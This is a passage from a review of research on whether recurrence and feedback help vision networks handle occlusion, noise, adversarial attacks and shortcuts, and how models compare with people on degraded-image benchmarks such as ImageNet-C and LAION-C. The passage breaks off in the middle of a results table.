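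Among networks with the same number of layers, the recurrent ones did better. To find out why, Kang and colleagues stopped a recurrent network after its first step. This network had the same parameters as the full version but did worse than all the others, including the feed-forward ones. Running recurrent networks for five steps instead of two also made them clearly more accurate without adding any parameters. Across all 23 architectures, accuracy was only weakly related to the number of parameters but strongly related to computational depth. For a standard recurrent network, this depth is the number of layers plus the number of times it repeats them. The benefit of depth levelled off at around eight steps.

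The 12-layer feed-forward network outperformed most of the recurrent ones and was nearly as accurate as the best, which ran for ten steps. It was also much wider than the smallest feed-forward network, so comparing those two doesn't by itself isolate the effect of depth. But doubling the width without adding layers helped only somewhat, and the experiments that varied the number of recurrent steps kept the width fixed.

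In another control, the researchers forced some of the 12 layers to share weights, as the layers of an unrolled recurrent network do. If repeating the same operation especially helped with occlusion, this network should have beaten the ordinary 12-layer one, but it did slightly worse. Repetition therefore seems to be a way of gaining depth with fewer parameters, not a better way of handling hidden objects. Kang and colleagues stress this efficiency, since recurrent networks did far better than feed-forward ones with the same number of parameters.

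These results explain much of the earlier disagreement. Tang and colleagues hadn't trained their feed-forward networks on hidden objects, and Rajaei and colleagues had compared networks of very different depth. Spoerer and colleagues, like Ernst and colleagues, had also used two-layer controls that were shallower than the recurrent networks they were compared with.

Depth doesn't account for everything, though, because a connection that adds depth helps only if the network learns to use it. In Spoerer and colleagues' BT, a signal can go up, down and up again at each step. This gives BT a depth of 9, compared with 6 for BL, but BL made fewer errors in every occlusion task. Kang and colleagues also found that many arrangements of top-down connections were hard to train and performed poorly, and presented only the four that could compete with the lateral networks.

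### Whether a network uses the object in front

Networks with similar accuracy could still be using different methods. A network might identify a partly hidden object from its visible parts alone, or it might also use what it has learned about the object in front to explain away the missing parts. Kang and colleagues tried to distinguish these methods by changing what the networks had to report.

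Researchers trained some versions of each architecture to identify only the hidden object and others to identify both objects. Almost all the recurrent networks that gave the front object first were better at identifying the hidden object than versions trained to identify only that. Feed-forward networks, which gave both answers at once, became slightly worse at identifying the hidden object when trained on both. Recurrent networks did not identify the front object any better when they first had to identify the hidden one, which is evidence against the idea that a second training target improves learning in general. Explaining away predicts this result, because nothing covers the front object.

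The order of the answers affected accuracy. One network gave its answer for the front object at the first step and for the hidden object at the second. Another gave its answer for the hidden object at the second step and for the front object at the third. Both did the same amount of processing before giving the hidden object, but the first was more accurate.

The researchers repeated the comparison with CORnet-R, from the same family as the CORnet that Kar et al. tested. They trained it on images of three-dimensional objects in artificial rooms, with one object hiding 30 to 50% of another. Giving the front object first again improved accuracy on the hidden one at every number of steps they tested, although the improvement shrank as the steps increased. CORnet-R's recurrent connections stay within each area, so the effect doesn't depend on feedback from later areas to earlier ones.

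In a further experiment, the researchers let a recurrent network process an image for one step, then replaced its internal state with that of an identical network that had processed a different image. Both images contained the same hidden object, but the object in front differed in category, orientation or both. The swap made the network significantly worse at identifying the hidden object, especially when it replaced the state of the lower layers. The corresponding swap had little effect on identifying the front object.

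This is good evidence that the first step's state matters for the hidden object, but that state contains more than the occluder's identity. Kang and colleagues checked that the overall amount of occlusion hadn't changed significantly, but a bag and a boot can hide the same share of a pullover while leaving different parts visible. The swapped state could therefore still contain misleading information about the pullover itself.

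The most revealing test used only feed-forward networks, which identified the front object at an intermediate layer and the hidden object at a later one. The smallest network identified the front object after two convolutional layers and the hidden object after three, with one fully connected layer before each answer. The researchers compared each network with a reversed version that kept the hidden object's answer at the same depth but moved the front object's answer after it. Identifying the front object first improved accuracy on the hidden object in all three designs they tried.

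Kang and colleagues write in their abstract that explaining away arises in recurrent but not feed-forward networks. This is true of the feed-forward networks that gave both answers together, but those that gave them in sequence did show the effect. In their discussion, they accept that the advantage comes from using information about the occluder and doesn't strictly require recurrence. They also limit the claim about recurrent networks to cases where the task made the networks identify the occluder first, and even then they call the improvement modest.

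Their last model takes the two-object image and a separate image of the object in front, generates a picture of the complete hidden object, and revises that picture over five steps. A classifier trained only on whole objects did almost as well on these restored pictures as another classifier did after training on occluded images. Without the restoration, the first classifier's accuracy was about 20% lower. Restoring an image proved harder than classifying it, and the model performed worse when the hidden object could appear at any position and angle, unless additional networks first computed how to rotate it back.

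In the same experiments, classifiers trained only on whole objects generalised badly to occluded ones, while classifiers trained only on heavily occluded objects did even better on whole objects than on occluded ones. A feed-forward network may therefore fail on occluded objects because it was not trained on them.

### Showing people the object in front beforehand

People can't stop being aware of the front object, so Kang and colleagues instead showed it to them in advance on some trials of an online experiment. Participants saw a single object for 500 ms and then, after a gap of 25 or 50 ms, two overlapping objects for 400 ms. The single object was either the one about to appear in front or a random object. The front object covered 70 to 90% of the one behind it, and participants then chose which of two pictures showed the object at the back.

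Participants were right 76.5% of the time after seeing the front object and 72.5% after seeing a random one. The improvement in accuracy was 4.4 percentage points when the occlusion was lightest, 4.3 at the middle level and 3.0 when it was heaviest. Participants also responded faster after seeing the front object, in 0.935 seconds on average instead of 0.974.

Only 41 of the 182 people who started the task passed the quality checks, which excluded those who responded implausibly fast, missed too many attention tests or scored below 55%. These are reasonable rules for an online experiment with paid volunteers, and each remaining participant did both kinds of trial. But excluding more than three quarters of the sample makes it harder to know how widely the result applies.

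Kang and colleagues argue that ordinary priming can't explain the result. Priming makes people quicker to recognise something they have just seen, or more inclined to choose it, but here they had to identify the other object. Simpler explanations than a correction for missing features remain. Recognising the front object sooner leaves more time and attention for the one behind it. The experiment also had no trials without a preview, so the random object may have distracted people rather than the right object helping them.

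Even if people did explain away the front object, the experiment provides little evidence about feedback within a single glance. People had to hold information from the preview in memory until the second picture appeared, so the result may not show what the visual system does when both objects appear together without a preview.

### People and networks on sixteen kinds of difficult image

Maniquet, Op de Beeck and Costantino asked whether recurrence makes networks behave more like people across many kinds of difficulty. For *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition*, they started with 80 pictures of people, cats, birds, trees, fire hydrants, buildings, buses and bananas. They chose 16 manipulations that earlier research had linked to recurrent processing:

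| Manipulation | Versions |
|---|---|
| Clutter behind the object | Light or heavy |
| Black blobs in front of the object | 40 or 80% hidden, by many small or a few large blobs |
| Parts of the object deleted | 40 or 80% removed, in many small or a few large discs |
| A surface with holes in front of the object | 40 or 80% hidden, with many small or a few large holes |
| Scrambled image structure | Coarse or fine detail |

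The analysis included 218 people, who saw each picture for 50 ms, followed by a mask or a blank screen. The researchers split the 17 conditions, one of which used untouched pictures, into nine easy ones (accuracy above 90%) and eight hard ones (below 90%). The mask significantly reduced accuracy in the hard conditions (p = 0.002) but not in the easy ones (p = 0.2). People also responded more slowly in conditions where the mask reduced accuracy more, with a correlation of 0.92.

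Maniquet and colleagues treat the mask's effect and the slower responses as signs of recurrent processing. As in the earlier masking studies, both could also occur just because the images are harder to recognize, so they don't show that people need feedback for these images.

The researchers then tested 15 networks, nine recurrent and six feed-forward. Some belonged to the CORnet family, some were larger variants of Spoerer and colleagues' B, BT, BL and BLT, and two were VGG networks, a deep feed-forward design. They also built deeper feed-forward versions of CORnet and B with about as many parameters as their large recurrent counterparts. They trained the networks on ImageNet, then on 32,000 photographs of the eight categories, and tested 20 copies of each.

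Recurrent networks did better than their smaller feed-forward relatives, but differed little from feed-forward networks of similar size. Networks with more parameters were more accurate (correlation 0.69), and this relationship was stronger in the hard conditions (0.75) than in the easy ones (0.55). Once the researchers controlled for size, architecture had no significant effect (p = 0.34). The largest network, VGG16, has 110 million parameters and no recurrent connections, and was on average about 10% more accurate than the others. With only 15 networks, the analysis can't exclude a small effect of architecture, but it shows no sign of the large one the researchers expected.

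This result is compatible with Kang and colleagues' finding that parameter count mattered little and depth mattered a lot, because Maniquet and colleagues made their feed-forward networks larger by adding layers. Size and depth increased together, so we can't tell from their analysis which one improved accuracy. Kang and colleagues could separate the two by running the same recurrent network for more steps.

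Larger networks also matched people better on which conditions were hard, again regardless of architecture. VGG16's accuracy across the 17 conditions correlated with people's at 0.85. The deeper feed-forward version of CORnet reached 0.80 and that of B reached 0.77, each higher than every recurrent network in its family. But networks did much worse than people's scores would suggest when many small blobs hid 80% of an object, and surprisingly well when a surface with small holes hid just as much. The researchers suggest that the large area of black in the second kind of picture may have distracted people.

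### Whether the mistakes match

A network could be as accurate as people and still make different mistakes. Maniquet and colleagues therefore built confusion matrices, tables of how often each category received each answer, for people and for each network. They removed the correct answers and correlated each network's remaining entries with those for people. The correlation will be higher if, for example, a network mislabels cats as birds as often as people do.

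Recurrent networks matched people's mistakes less well than feed-forward ones. Among the nine recurrent networks, the larger ones matched worst, with a correlation of −0.84 between size and match. Feed-forward networks showed no significant relationship between the two. The table gives the average correlation with people's mistakes, and the correlation between the mistakes of two halves of the human group, which indicates how consistent people are with each other:

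| | Recurrent networks | Feed-forward networks | Two halves of the human group |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a mask | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Without a mask | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.36 |

The researchers expected recurrent networks to match people better when no mask interrupted recurrent processing. They describe the trends with and without a mask as similar, because feed-forward networks matched people better in both conditions. But the recurrent networks' match doubled without the mask, even though people were less consistent with each other. This change is in the direction the researchers predicted, so recurrent networks may still capture something about later processing despite their poorer match overall.

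The networks had little opportunity to learn how to handle an occluder. Maniquet and colleagues added none of the 16 manipulations to the training images, and the task did not require the networks to identify the object in front. In Kang and colleagues' experiments, explaining away appeared only in networks that had to identify the object in front before identifying the hidden one.

The form of feedback was also simple. Two of the CORnet versions with top-down connections average each later layer's signal over all its filters before sending it to an earlier layer. The earlier layer receives a map of how much activity there was at each location, without information about which features caused it. Such a map could draw attention to a location but could hardly indicate whether an edge belongs to a book or a mug. The researchers found no clear difference between lateral and top-down connections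 in any condition, and they say that more biologically realistic connections might produce one.

### Where recurrence does match people better

All the networks above are convolutional, and most are small by current standards. Each runs for a fixed number of steps on a still image, so these comparisons don't test whether recurrence helps by allowing more time for harder images or by connecting one moment to the next. Maniquet and colleagues cite evidence that recurrent networks predict people's response times better than feed-forward networks of the same size, and they suggest studying how answers develop over time instead of only the final answer.

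In the thesis chapter *Lateral recurrence supports dynamic object recognition*, Sörensen, Bohté and colleagues compared people with networks that have lateral but no top-down connections. The three tasks were detecting an object in a rapid stream of images, recognising objects with and without a mask, and deciding whether an object is animate. The first two measure how accuracy changes with the time available, and the third provides response times.

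Their main network, BLresnet, combines lateral connections with a ResNet design. An earlier network from the same group had matched people when each image in the stream lasted 13 to 80 ms, but fell short at 160 ms. BLresnet matched them at 160 ms too, so the earlier failure didn't show that slower streams require top-down feedback. With enough computational depth, BLresnet reproduced the way masks and complex backgrounds reduce people's accuracy. Most of the networks with stable lateral connections predicted human response times about equally well.

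The researchers conclude that lateral recurrence is essential for matching these patterns. For streams of images this is almost true by definition, because a feed-forward network that processes each image separately has no memory of the previous one, so a new image can't interfere with the last. The result supports recurrent networks as models of how recognition develops over time, but it doesn't show that recognizing a half-hidden object in a still image requires recurrence.

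On still photographs, BLresnet had no clear advantage. The larger version reached 71.7% accuracy on ImageNet with 21.8 million parameters, comparable to feed-forward networks with matched parameter counts. Sörensen and colleagues also retrained an older recurrent network, BLnet, with their new training procedure, and its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 69.7% without any change to its architecture. Since training alone can make this much difference, a gap of a few points in any comparison of architectures may come from how well the training procedure suits each network.

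In the masking task, people's accuracy kept improving with more time after the image disappeared, while BLresnet's improved much less. Feedback from later areas might explain the difference, but Sörensen and colleagues would need to add top-down connections to the network to test this.

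## Whether added feedback or memory protects a network against noise, attack and shortcuts

Some researchers compare one trained network's answers with a loop switched on and off, which avoids comparing networks that were trained differently. The loop still adds processing steps, so any improvement could come from greater computational depth, as in the occlusion experiments.

### The predictive-coding update

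Predictive coding is a theory of the brain in which each visual area predicts the activity of the area below it and uses the error to correct its own activity. In *Predify*, Choksi, Mozafari and colleagues (2021) added this process to VGG16 and EfficientNetB0, two feed-forward convolutional networks already trained on ImageNet. They divided VGG16 into five stages and EfficientNetB0 into eight, and added feedback connections from each stage to the one below.

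An image first passes through the network as usual. Each stage then updates its activity *e* repeatedly, and the update for stage *n* has four terms:

e(n, t + 1) = β · W_f · e(n − 1, t + 1) + λ · W_b · e(n + 1, t) + (1 − β − λ) · e(n, t) − α · ∇ε(n − 1, t)

The first term is the feed-forward drive, which is the input from the stage below through the original weights W_f. The second is the feedback prediction, in which the stage above predicts stage *n*'s activity through the feedback weights W_b. The third is memory, which keeps part of stage *n*'s previous activity.

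The fourth term is error correction. Stage *n* also predicts the activity of the stage below, and ε is the mean squared difference between that prediction and the actual activity. The gradient ∇ε is the direction of change in stage *n* that would increase this error fastest, so subtracting it improves the prediction.

The default settings were β = 0.8, λ = 0.1 and α = 0.01, which leaves 0.1 for memory. Suppose noise has weakened a unit that responds to handles, so that its drive and current activity are both 0.2, while the stage above predicts 1. Ignoring the small error correction, its new activity is 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.28. If the drive and the prediction stay the same, the unit settles at about 0.29. Feedback has only a small effect at these settings because the drive from the image has eight times its weight.

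Choksi and colleagues left the original weights unchanged and trained the feedback weights to reconstruct each stage's activity from the stage above, using ordinary photographs without labels or added noise. Before the first feedback update, the network produces the same outputs as the original feed-forward network.

### What the loop gained on noisy images

The researchers added random noise to ImageNet photographs and measured accuracy before the first update and after 15 updates:

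| Accuracy (%) by noise level | VGG16, loop off | VGG16, 15 updates | EfficientNetB0, loop off | EfficientNetB0, 15 updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 71.5 | 77.3 | 75.4 |
| 0.5 | 35.6 | 38.6 | 57.7 | 56.2 |
| 0.75 | 16.7 | 18.5 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| 1.0 | 5.6 | 7.1 | 17.0 | 23.6 |

The loop improved accuracy in five of the six noisy conditions, by 1.5 to 6.6 percentage points. It made EfficientNetB0 slightly worse at the lowest noise level and on clean photographs. Choosing a better feed-forward network helped much more. With both loops off, EfficientNetB0 beat VGG16 by 22 points at a noise level of 0.5.

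Choksi and colleagues also used ImageNet-C, a standard test with 19 kinds of image corruption. With the default settings, the loop reduced errors for several kinds of random noise but didn't improve the overall score. The score improved only after the researchers tuned the settings on images with Gaussian noise. The feed-forward networks were not similarly adjusted for noise, so the tuning may account for part of this improvement. However, the loop also improved a version of EfficientNetB0 that was already robust to these corruptions.

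Adding the loop to ResNets was harder. It made them more robust to noise when the researchers chose separate settings for each type of noise, but they struggled to find one group of settings that worked for all types. People who deploy a system rarely know in advance what kind of noise it will encounter.

The researchers attribute the gains to the loop moving the network's response to a noisy image closer to its response to the clean version. They measured this movement in every stage of both networks. But improvements in the reconstructed images matched the gains in accuracy less consistently. At the highest noise level, reconstruction error fell by 6% in VGG16 and by less than 1% in EfficientNetB0, although EfficientNetB0 gained more accuracy.

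An earlier predictive-coding network shows how a weak baseline can make recurrence look useful. Wen and colleagues reported that recurrence raised the network's accuracy from about 60% to more than 70%. Choksi and colleagues reran the code with a better learning-rate schedule and brought the feed-forward version up to 70%. With added normalisation layers, the feed-forward version averaged 72%, about the same as the recurrent network, which did not improve in the same way with those layers.

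Using feedback during training might also make a network more robust later, when it runs without feedback. *Recurrent Feedback Improves Feedforward Representations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reports that training with feedback makes the feed-forward connections themselves more robust to noise, occlusion and attack.

### Comparing the loop with people's brain signals

Guo, Choksi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Coding inspired convolutional networks can capture the neural dynamics*, tested whether the Predify version of VGG16 also resembles the brain more closely. They used EEG recordings from 34 people who viewed 121 control images and 121 challenge images, which showed occluded, deformed or partial objects. The images were chosen by comparing people with AlexNet, as Kar et al. had done with monkeys.

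The researchers predicted the EEG signals from a weighted sum of the network's activity, with and without the feedback loop. Ten rounds of updating improved the predictions from the first three of the network's five stages. Predictions from the last two stages improved little or got worse, and the fifth stage receives no feedback.

From about 170 to 220 ms after an image appeared, the first three stages predicted the signals for challenge images better than those for control images. Between 200 and 220 ms, the difference also grew with more updates. The timing fits the late responses to difficult images in other recordings, although the researchers call the effects moderate.

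This experiment measured similarity to brain signals, not accuracy. Guo and colleagues used a feedback weight of 0.5, five times the default Choksi and colleagues used in their noise tests, so the two sets of results don't describe the same network behaviour. The feedback loop also gave the network more processing than plain VGG16, and Loke and colleagues had already found that some extra feed-forward layers improve EEG predictions.

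### Why a loop can make attacks fail without making a network robust

An adversarial attack makes a small, calculated change to an image so that a network gives the wrong answer. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's weights and uses them to compute a gradient, which describes how a tiny change in each pixel would affect the network's error. The attacker changes the pixels in the direction that increases the error, then repeats. A black-box attack doesn't use this gradient. The attacker might instead try random changes or reuse images that fooled another network.

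A loop can interfere with white-box attacks by making the gradient useless. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attribute this to how deep the network becomes when the loop is unrolled. The gradient is a product of one factor per step, so it can shrink towards zero or grow very large.

A loop with a single number shows how this can happen without any gain in robustness. Suppose a network answers "mug" if *h* is positive and "bowl" if it is negative, and repeatedly applies

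h → (3h − h³) / 2

The loop moves a positive *h* between 0 and 1 towards 1, and a negative *h* between 0 and −1 towards −1, so it never changes the answer. If *h* starts at 0.1, an attacker can turn "mug" into "bowl" by pushing that starting value just below zero, whether or not the loop runs.

But the loop greatly shrinks the gradient. With the loop off, a small change in the starting number changes the final number by the same amount. After ten steps with the loop on, it changes the final number by only about a hundred-millionth of that amount. In the single-precision arithmetic common in neural networks, *h* then rounds to exactly 1, and from the eleventh step the computed gradient is zero. The gradient then gives an attack no direction in which to change the starting number, although the distance to the wrong answer is the same as before.

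This problem, called gradient masking, was widespread in defences against attack. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018 and found that seven depended on unusable gradients. They defeated six completely and one partly, for example by replacing the part that blocked the gradient with an easier calculation. One warning sign they list is a black-box attack that works better than a white-box one, since the white-box attacker has more information and should do at least as well.

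A generative feedback network shows why researchers need to test networks against several attacks. In *Neural Networks with Recurrent Generative Feedback*, Huang, Gornet and colleagues (2020) used the network's current guess to generate the image features expected for that guess, then repeated the classification until the guess and the features agreed. They used both clean and attacked images to train versions with and without feedback.

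On CIFAR-10, a white-box attack on the first pass alone left the feedback network with 48.7% accuracy when it averaged its answers over all passes. An attack through the whole loop used more information but left the network with 55.0%. Huang and colleagues attribute the weakness of whole-loop attacks partly to the depth of the unrolled network, the problem Athalye and colleagues describe.

They guarded against this by reporting each network's lowest accuracy under any of their attacks. By that measure, the network with feedback still did better, at 48.7% compared with 42.3% for the ordinary network. But feedback made the network more vulnerable to an attack that estimated the gradient by trial and error. When that attack targeted the whole loop, accuracy fell to 58.8%, compared with 66.6% for the ordinary network.

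Choksi and colleagues also found that their loop made attacks less successful on average. Their tests included a black-box attack on EfficientNetB0, which makes masking a less likely explanation, but they tried it on only 100 images. They say that, overall, fooling the networks took a slightly larger change, and that both networks remained far from the best defences.

### More refinement steps in a motion network

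RAFT is a network that estimates optical flow, or how each part of a scene moves from one video frame to the next. It makes a first estimate and refines it repeatedly with the same recurrent connections, so a user can choose the number of refinement steps without changing RAFT's weights.

In *Measuring Robustness and Efficiency in a Connectome-Constrained Fly Visual System Model*, Garcia-Duran, Rodriguez-Garcia and colleagues (2026) ran RAFT for 1, 6 and 12 steps and trained a small classifier on its output to decide whether an approaching object would hit or miss the viewer. The attacks changed the pattern on the object's surface, with a limit on either the total change or the largest change at any point. The researchers defined robustness as average accuracy over a range of attack strengths, with 1 as a perfect score.

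They also trained a version of RAFT on the coarse images that they gave to their model of a fly's visual system. This version had only 721 sampling points, and the researchers trained it on one set of animated film scenes. The table gives its results beside those of standard RAFT:

| Robustness to white-box attack | 1 step | 6 steps | 12 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard RAFT, total change limited | 0.625 | 0.657 | 0.766 |
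| Standard RAFT, largest change limited | 0.674 | 0.703 | 0.793 |
| Coarse-image RAFT, total change limited | 0.531 | 0.516 | 0.524 |
| Coarse-image RAFT, largest change limited | 0.631 | 0.651 | 0.632 |

More steps clearly helped standard RAFT but had little or no consistent effect on the coarse-image version, so the benefit depends on training or input as well as on the loop. Twelve steps take about three times as much computation as one. The researchers tested only one trained network of each design.

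Some of standard RAFT's improvement may be gradient masking. More steps didn't make it more robust to black-box attacks. At 12 steps, patterns made to fool other networks reduced its score to 0.741, while the comparable attack using RAFT's own gradients reduced it only to 0.793. Athalye and colleagues describe such a gap as a warning sign of gradient masking. At six steps, the attack using RAFT's own gradients did more damage, as expected.

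The evidence for masking is mixed. A black-box attack that estimated gradients from random changes left RAFT with 12 steps at 0.803, slightly above its score under the white-box attacks. But the attack was also fairly weak against RAFT with one step, which scored 0.784, so it may have missed a real benefit from the extra steps.

Masking can't explain RAFT's results on ordinary video disturbances, because these don't depend on gradients. More steps made RAFT more robust to flicker and to two kinds of noise across whole frames, made no difference to noise on the object's surface, and made it less robust to fog and random frame shifts. The paper's efficiency scores, which divide robustness by the logarithm of the computation, imply that robustness to flicker rose from about 0.44 with one step to 0.66 with twelve, while robustness to fog fell only slightly, from nearly 1 to about 0.98.

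The coarse-image version scored 0.992 under flicker with only six steps, so changing the input and training made more difference than adding steps. A feed-forward convolutional network became more robust to all the video disturbances when it received five or ten frames instead of two. Under fog, its score rose from about 0.81 with two frames to 0.94 with ten. This suggests some of the benefit people might credit to a network's memory can come from giving it more frames.

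### A video network with its memory reset

Memory carries information from one frame to the next, whereas RAFT's refinement steps reprocess the same pair of frames. In *Serial Dependence Emerges from Optimizing Vision for Noise Robustness*, Higashi, Sugihara and Tanaka (2026) trained networks with a recurrent memory to remove random noise from natural videos, then compared each network with its memory intact and with it reset to zero.

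The measure was mean squared error, the average squared difference between each pixel's brightness in the restored frame and in the original, on a scale from 0 to 1. At a noise level of 0.3, the error was 0.0052 with memory and 0.0060 without it. The gap between the two errors was small on clean video and grew to about 0.0018 at a noise level of 0.5.

Noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 has a variance of 0.09 before clipping pixel values to the allowed range. The network with its memory reset removed most of this noise, and keeping the memory reduced the remaining error by a further 13%. But the network with memory had seen five frames, while the reset network had seen only the last one. Averaging five noisy views of a still scene reduces noise whether a recurrent network stores them or a feed-forward network receives them together. The comparison therefore shows that earlier frames help,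 but it doesn't show that a network needs recurrence to use them.

Memory also introduced a new kind of error. When the researchers showed the networks striped patterns at random angles, each restored pattern tilted towards the angle of the previous pattern. A network trained without noise showed no significant bias. Among the networks trained with noise, the peak bias increased from 0.51 degrees at the lowest noise level to 2.90 degrees at the highest.

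Higashi and colleagues found a similar bias in people and consider it a by-product of a good strategy for noisy conditions. The previous frame predicts the next one well in natural video but not in a random sequence. Under Geirhos and colleagues' definition, the previous frame had become a shortcut, which the network could use because it had memory.

### Whether feedback prevents shortcuts

Robustness to noise doesn't imply resistance to shortcuts. Noise makes the whole image harder to read, while a shortcut may be its clearest feature. If every training photograph of a cow shows grass, a feedback loop that cleans up a noisy photograph will restore the grass along with the cow. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) also notes that a degraded image can still contain a highly predictive shortcut.

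Feedback could even strengthen a shortcut. In the Hopfield network described earlier, the mug and the bowl share units 1, 2, 7 and 8, and differ in units 3 to 6. Suppose units 3 and 4 now represent the object's shape and units 5 and 6 its background, because each object always appeared against its own background when the network stored it. The network then receives a mug against the bowl's background, with unit 4 hidden:

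| | Units 1–2 | Units 3–4 (shape) | Units 5–6 | Units 7–8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | + + | + 0 | + + | − − |
| End | + + | − − | + + | − − |

Unit 3 correctly signals a mug at the start, but it receives −2 from each background unit and nothing from the rest. Its total is therefore −4, and it switches to −1. Unit 4 also switches to −1, and the network settles on "bowl". Recurrence has replaced correct evidence about the shape with what the background predicts.

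Predify's feedback could have a similar effect, because Choksi and colleagues trained it to reconstruct whatever usually appears in photographs. The update does not separate features that define an object from those that merely accompany it. A feedback loop could also help if several reliable features contradicted the misleading one and repeated updates gave them more influence. Which effect dominates depends on the training data and the learned weights.

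A direct test would train networks of equal depth, with and without feedback, on images with a planted misleading cue. A brief search found no such experiment. The closest paper on the role of training, *Early Cue Precision*, proposes that networks rely on a shortcut because the cue was reliable early in training. It presents this as an alternative to attributing shortcuts to convolutional networks alone.

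The paper measures a cue's reliability by how much information the cue gives about the correct label. With two equally common classes, a coloured square that always matches the label provides 1 bit. If it matches 90% of the time, it provides about 0.53 bits, and if it matches half the time, it provides none. Changing this reliability during training while keeping the architecture the same tests the effect of experience.

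*Shortcut Learning Susceptibility in Vision Classifiers* (2025) compares how readily different architectures learn shortcuts. It reconstructs images from the trained networks to examine whether they have stored the shortcut or meaningful features of the objects. The same method could help show whether feedback changes what a network learns as well as what it outputs.

To test whether feedback protects a network against shortcuts, researchers could add a square whose colour indicates the correct class in 95% of training images but a wrong class in the test images. Recording the network's answer after every update would show whether feedback corrects the first answer or increases the network's confidence in the class the square indicates. Comparison with a feed-forward network of the same depth would show whether any correction depends on feedback.

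## Comparing large vision models with people on degraded images

Researchers have trained feed-forward models that are much larger than those in the feedback experiments, and on many more images. These models allow a more direct test of whether recognising badly degraded objects requires feedback. If it does, people with plenty of time to look should outperform every feed-forward model.

### How a degradation benchmark works

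To build a degradation benchmark, researchers take ordinary photographs, damage them in several ways and at several strengths, and measure how often a model still names the object. They know what each original photograph shows, so they can score the answers even when the damaged version is barely recognisable. They need several strengths because at any single strength, all the scores might be near 100% or near chance.

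Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, each at five levels of severity. They also provided four extra corruptions, and Choksi and colleagues used all 19 to test their feedback loop.

Some corruptions do more damage than others, so the score compares each network's errors with AlexNet's:

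corruption error = (network's error rates added over the five levels) / (AlexNet's error rates added over the five levels)

On undamaged photographs, ResNet-50 made 45% fewer errors than AlexNet (23.9% against 43.5%), but on damaged ones it made only about 23% fewer, averaged over the 15 corruptions (a score of 76.7, with AlexNet's set at 100). Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that newer networks were more accurate overall but lost about as much accuracy as AlexNet when images were corrupted. They also discouraged researchers from training on the test corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to measure how a network handles unfamiliar damage.

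ImageNet-C has no matching human scores, and few people could choose among 1,000 classes that include more than a hundred breeds of dog. *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues, 2018) made the choice manageable by grouping ImageNet classes into 16 everyday categories, such as dog, chair and boat. People answer by clicking on one of 16 icons. A network's answer is the category whose classes have the highest total probability.

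### When people were far ahead

The 2018 study compared people with three feed-forward networks on 12 kinds of image manipulation, using 82,880 human trials in a laboratory. People and networks did about equally well when only the colours changed. People did better with every other manipulation, slightly for low contrast and by more for blur, random noise and rotation. The networks also began to favour certain answers as images became noisier, and with strong noise ResNet-152 classified almost every image as a bottle.

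The networks had no feedback, so the researchers tried to limit feedback in people by showing each image for 200 ms, followed by a mask. But 200 ms is long enough for signals to return from the inferior temporal cortex (IT), so people probably still used some feedback. Their lead over the networks is therefore compatible with the idea that feedback makes human vision robust.

A second experiment in the same study suggested another explanation, that training can make a network robust to a particular kind of distortion but not to distortion in general. A ResNet trained on one kind of distortion beat people on that distortion without any change to its architecture. But a network trained on salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white, fell to chance on uniform noise, although the two look much alike to people.

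The human lead was also large when real objects hid other objects. Zhu, Tang and colleagues (2019), in *Robustness of Object Recognition under Extreme Occlusion in Humans and Computational Models*, pasted two to four objects, such as animals and furniture, over each of 500 vehicles, usually hiding 60 to 80% of the vehicle. People given unlimited time were 93.3% accurate. The best standard network, VGG16, scored 62.6%, compared with 94.7% on the same vehicles in full view. The researchers had trained the networks only on vehicles in full view.

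That comparison exaggerates the gap. People typed whatever they thought they saw, and the researchers excluded 5,359 answers that fitted either none of the five vehicle types or more than one. The networks always had to choose one of the five. If every excluded answer counted as wrong, people's accuracy would be about 73%. The fair figure is between 73% and 93%, so people were still ahead.

Zhu and colleagues also tested the combination of AlexNet and a recurrent Hopfield network that Tang and colleagues had used to complete hidden objects. Adding recurrence improved accuracy from 40.9% to 46.8% when plain masks hid the objects, but it didn't help when real objects hid them, as happens in everyday life. This fits the earlier mug example, in which false features from the object in front led a Hopfield network to the wrong result.

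### Larger training sets

The gap between vision models and people on degraded images narrowed as training sets grew. In *Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?*, Wichmann and Geirhos (2023) reviewed results on 17 sets of altered images and found that architecture had little systematic influence on robustness. But networks trained on at least 14 million images came close to human performance, and two beat people overall. However, no network came near human accuracy on strongly blurred images.

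These results don't show whether the networks had learned to cope with unfamiliar damage or had seen more kinds of damage in training. ImageNet consists mostly of clean photographs, so in 2019 a foggy or badly compressed image was unfamiliar to a network trained on it. Later models learned from collections such as LAION, which contains hundreds of millions to billions of images and captions gathered from the web. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched this collection for the corruptions in ImageNet-C and easily found similar images, so a high score on ImageNet-C may reflect training on such images.

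Li and colleagues designed LAION-C to replace ImageNet-C, using distortions that should be rare even on the web. They offer two further reasons to think it is less familiar to models. On a standard measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, while ImageNet-C is about 40. Models also performed worse on LAION-C, but this is weak evidence, because an object that is nine-tenths covered would be hard to recognize however many such images a model had been trained on.

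### The results of LAION-C

LAION-C applies six distortions at five intensities to 273 photographs in each of 16 categories, which gives 131,040 images. The researchers tested 58 vision models, and also tested two commercial vision-language models, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on part of the set. Nineteen students took the test in a dark laboratory, with cash bonuses for high scores, and gave 11,400 answers. They saw each image for 2.5 seconds and then had 2 seconds to click on a category. They had practised on other distortions, so the six in the test were new to them.

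The table gives accuracy averaged over the five intensities. The best model is the highest scorer among the 18 whose results the paper lists separately. Guessing would give 6.25%.

| Distortion | What it does to the image | Average person (%) | Best person (%) | Best model (%) | ResNet-50 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with a small picture of similar colour | 50.8 | 58.0 | 53.6 | 28.0 |
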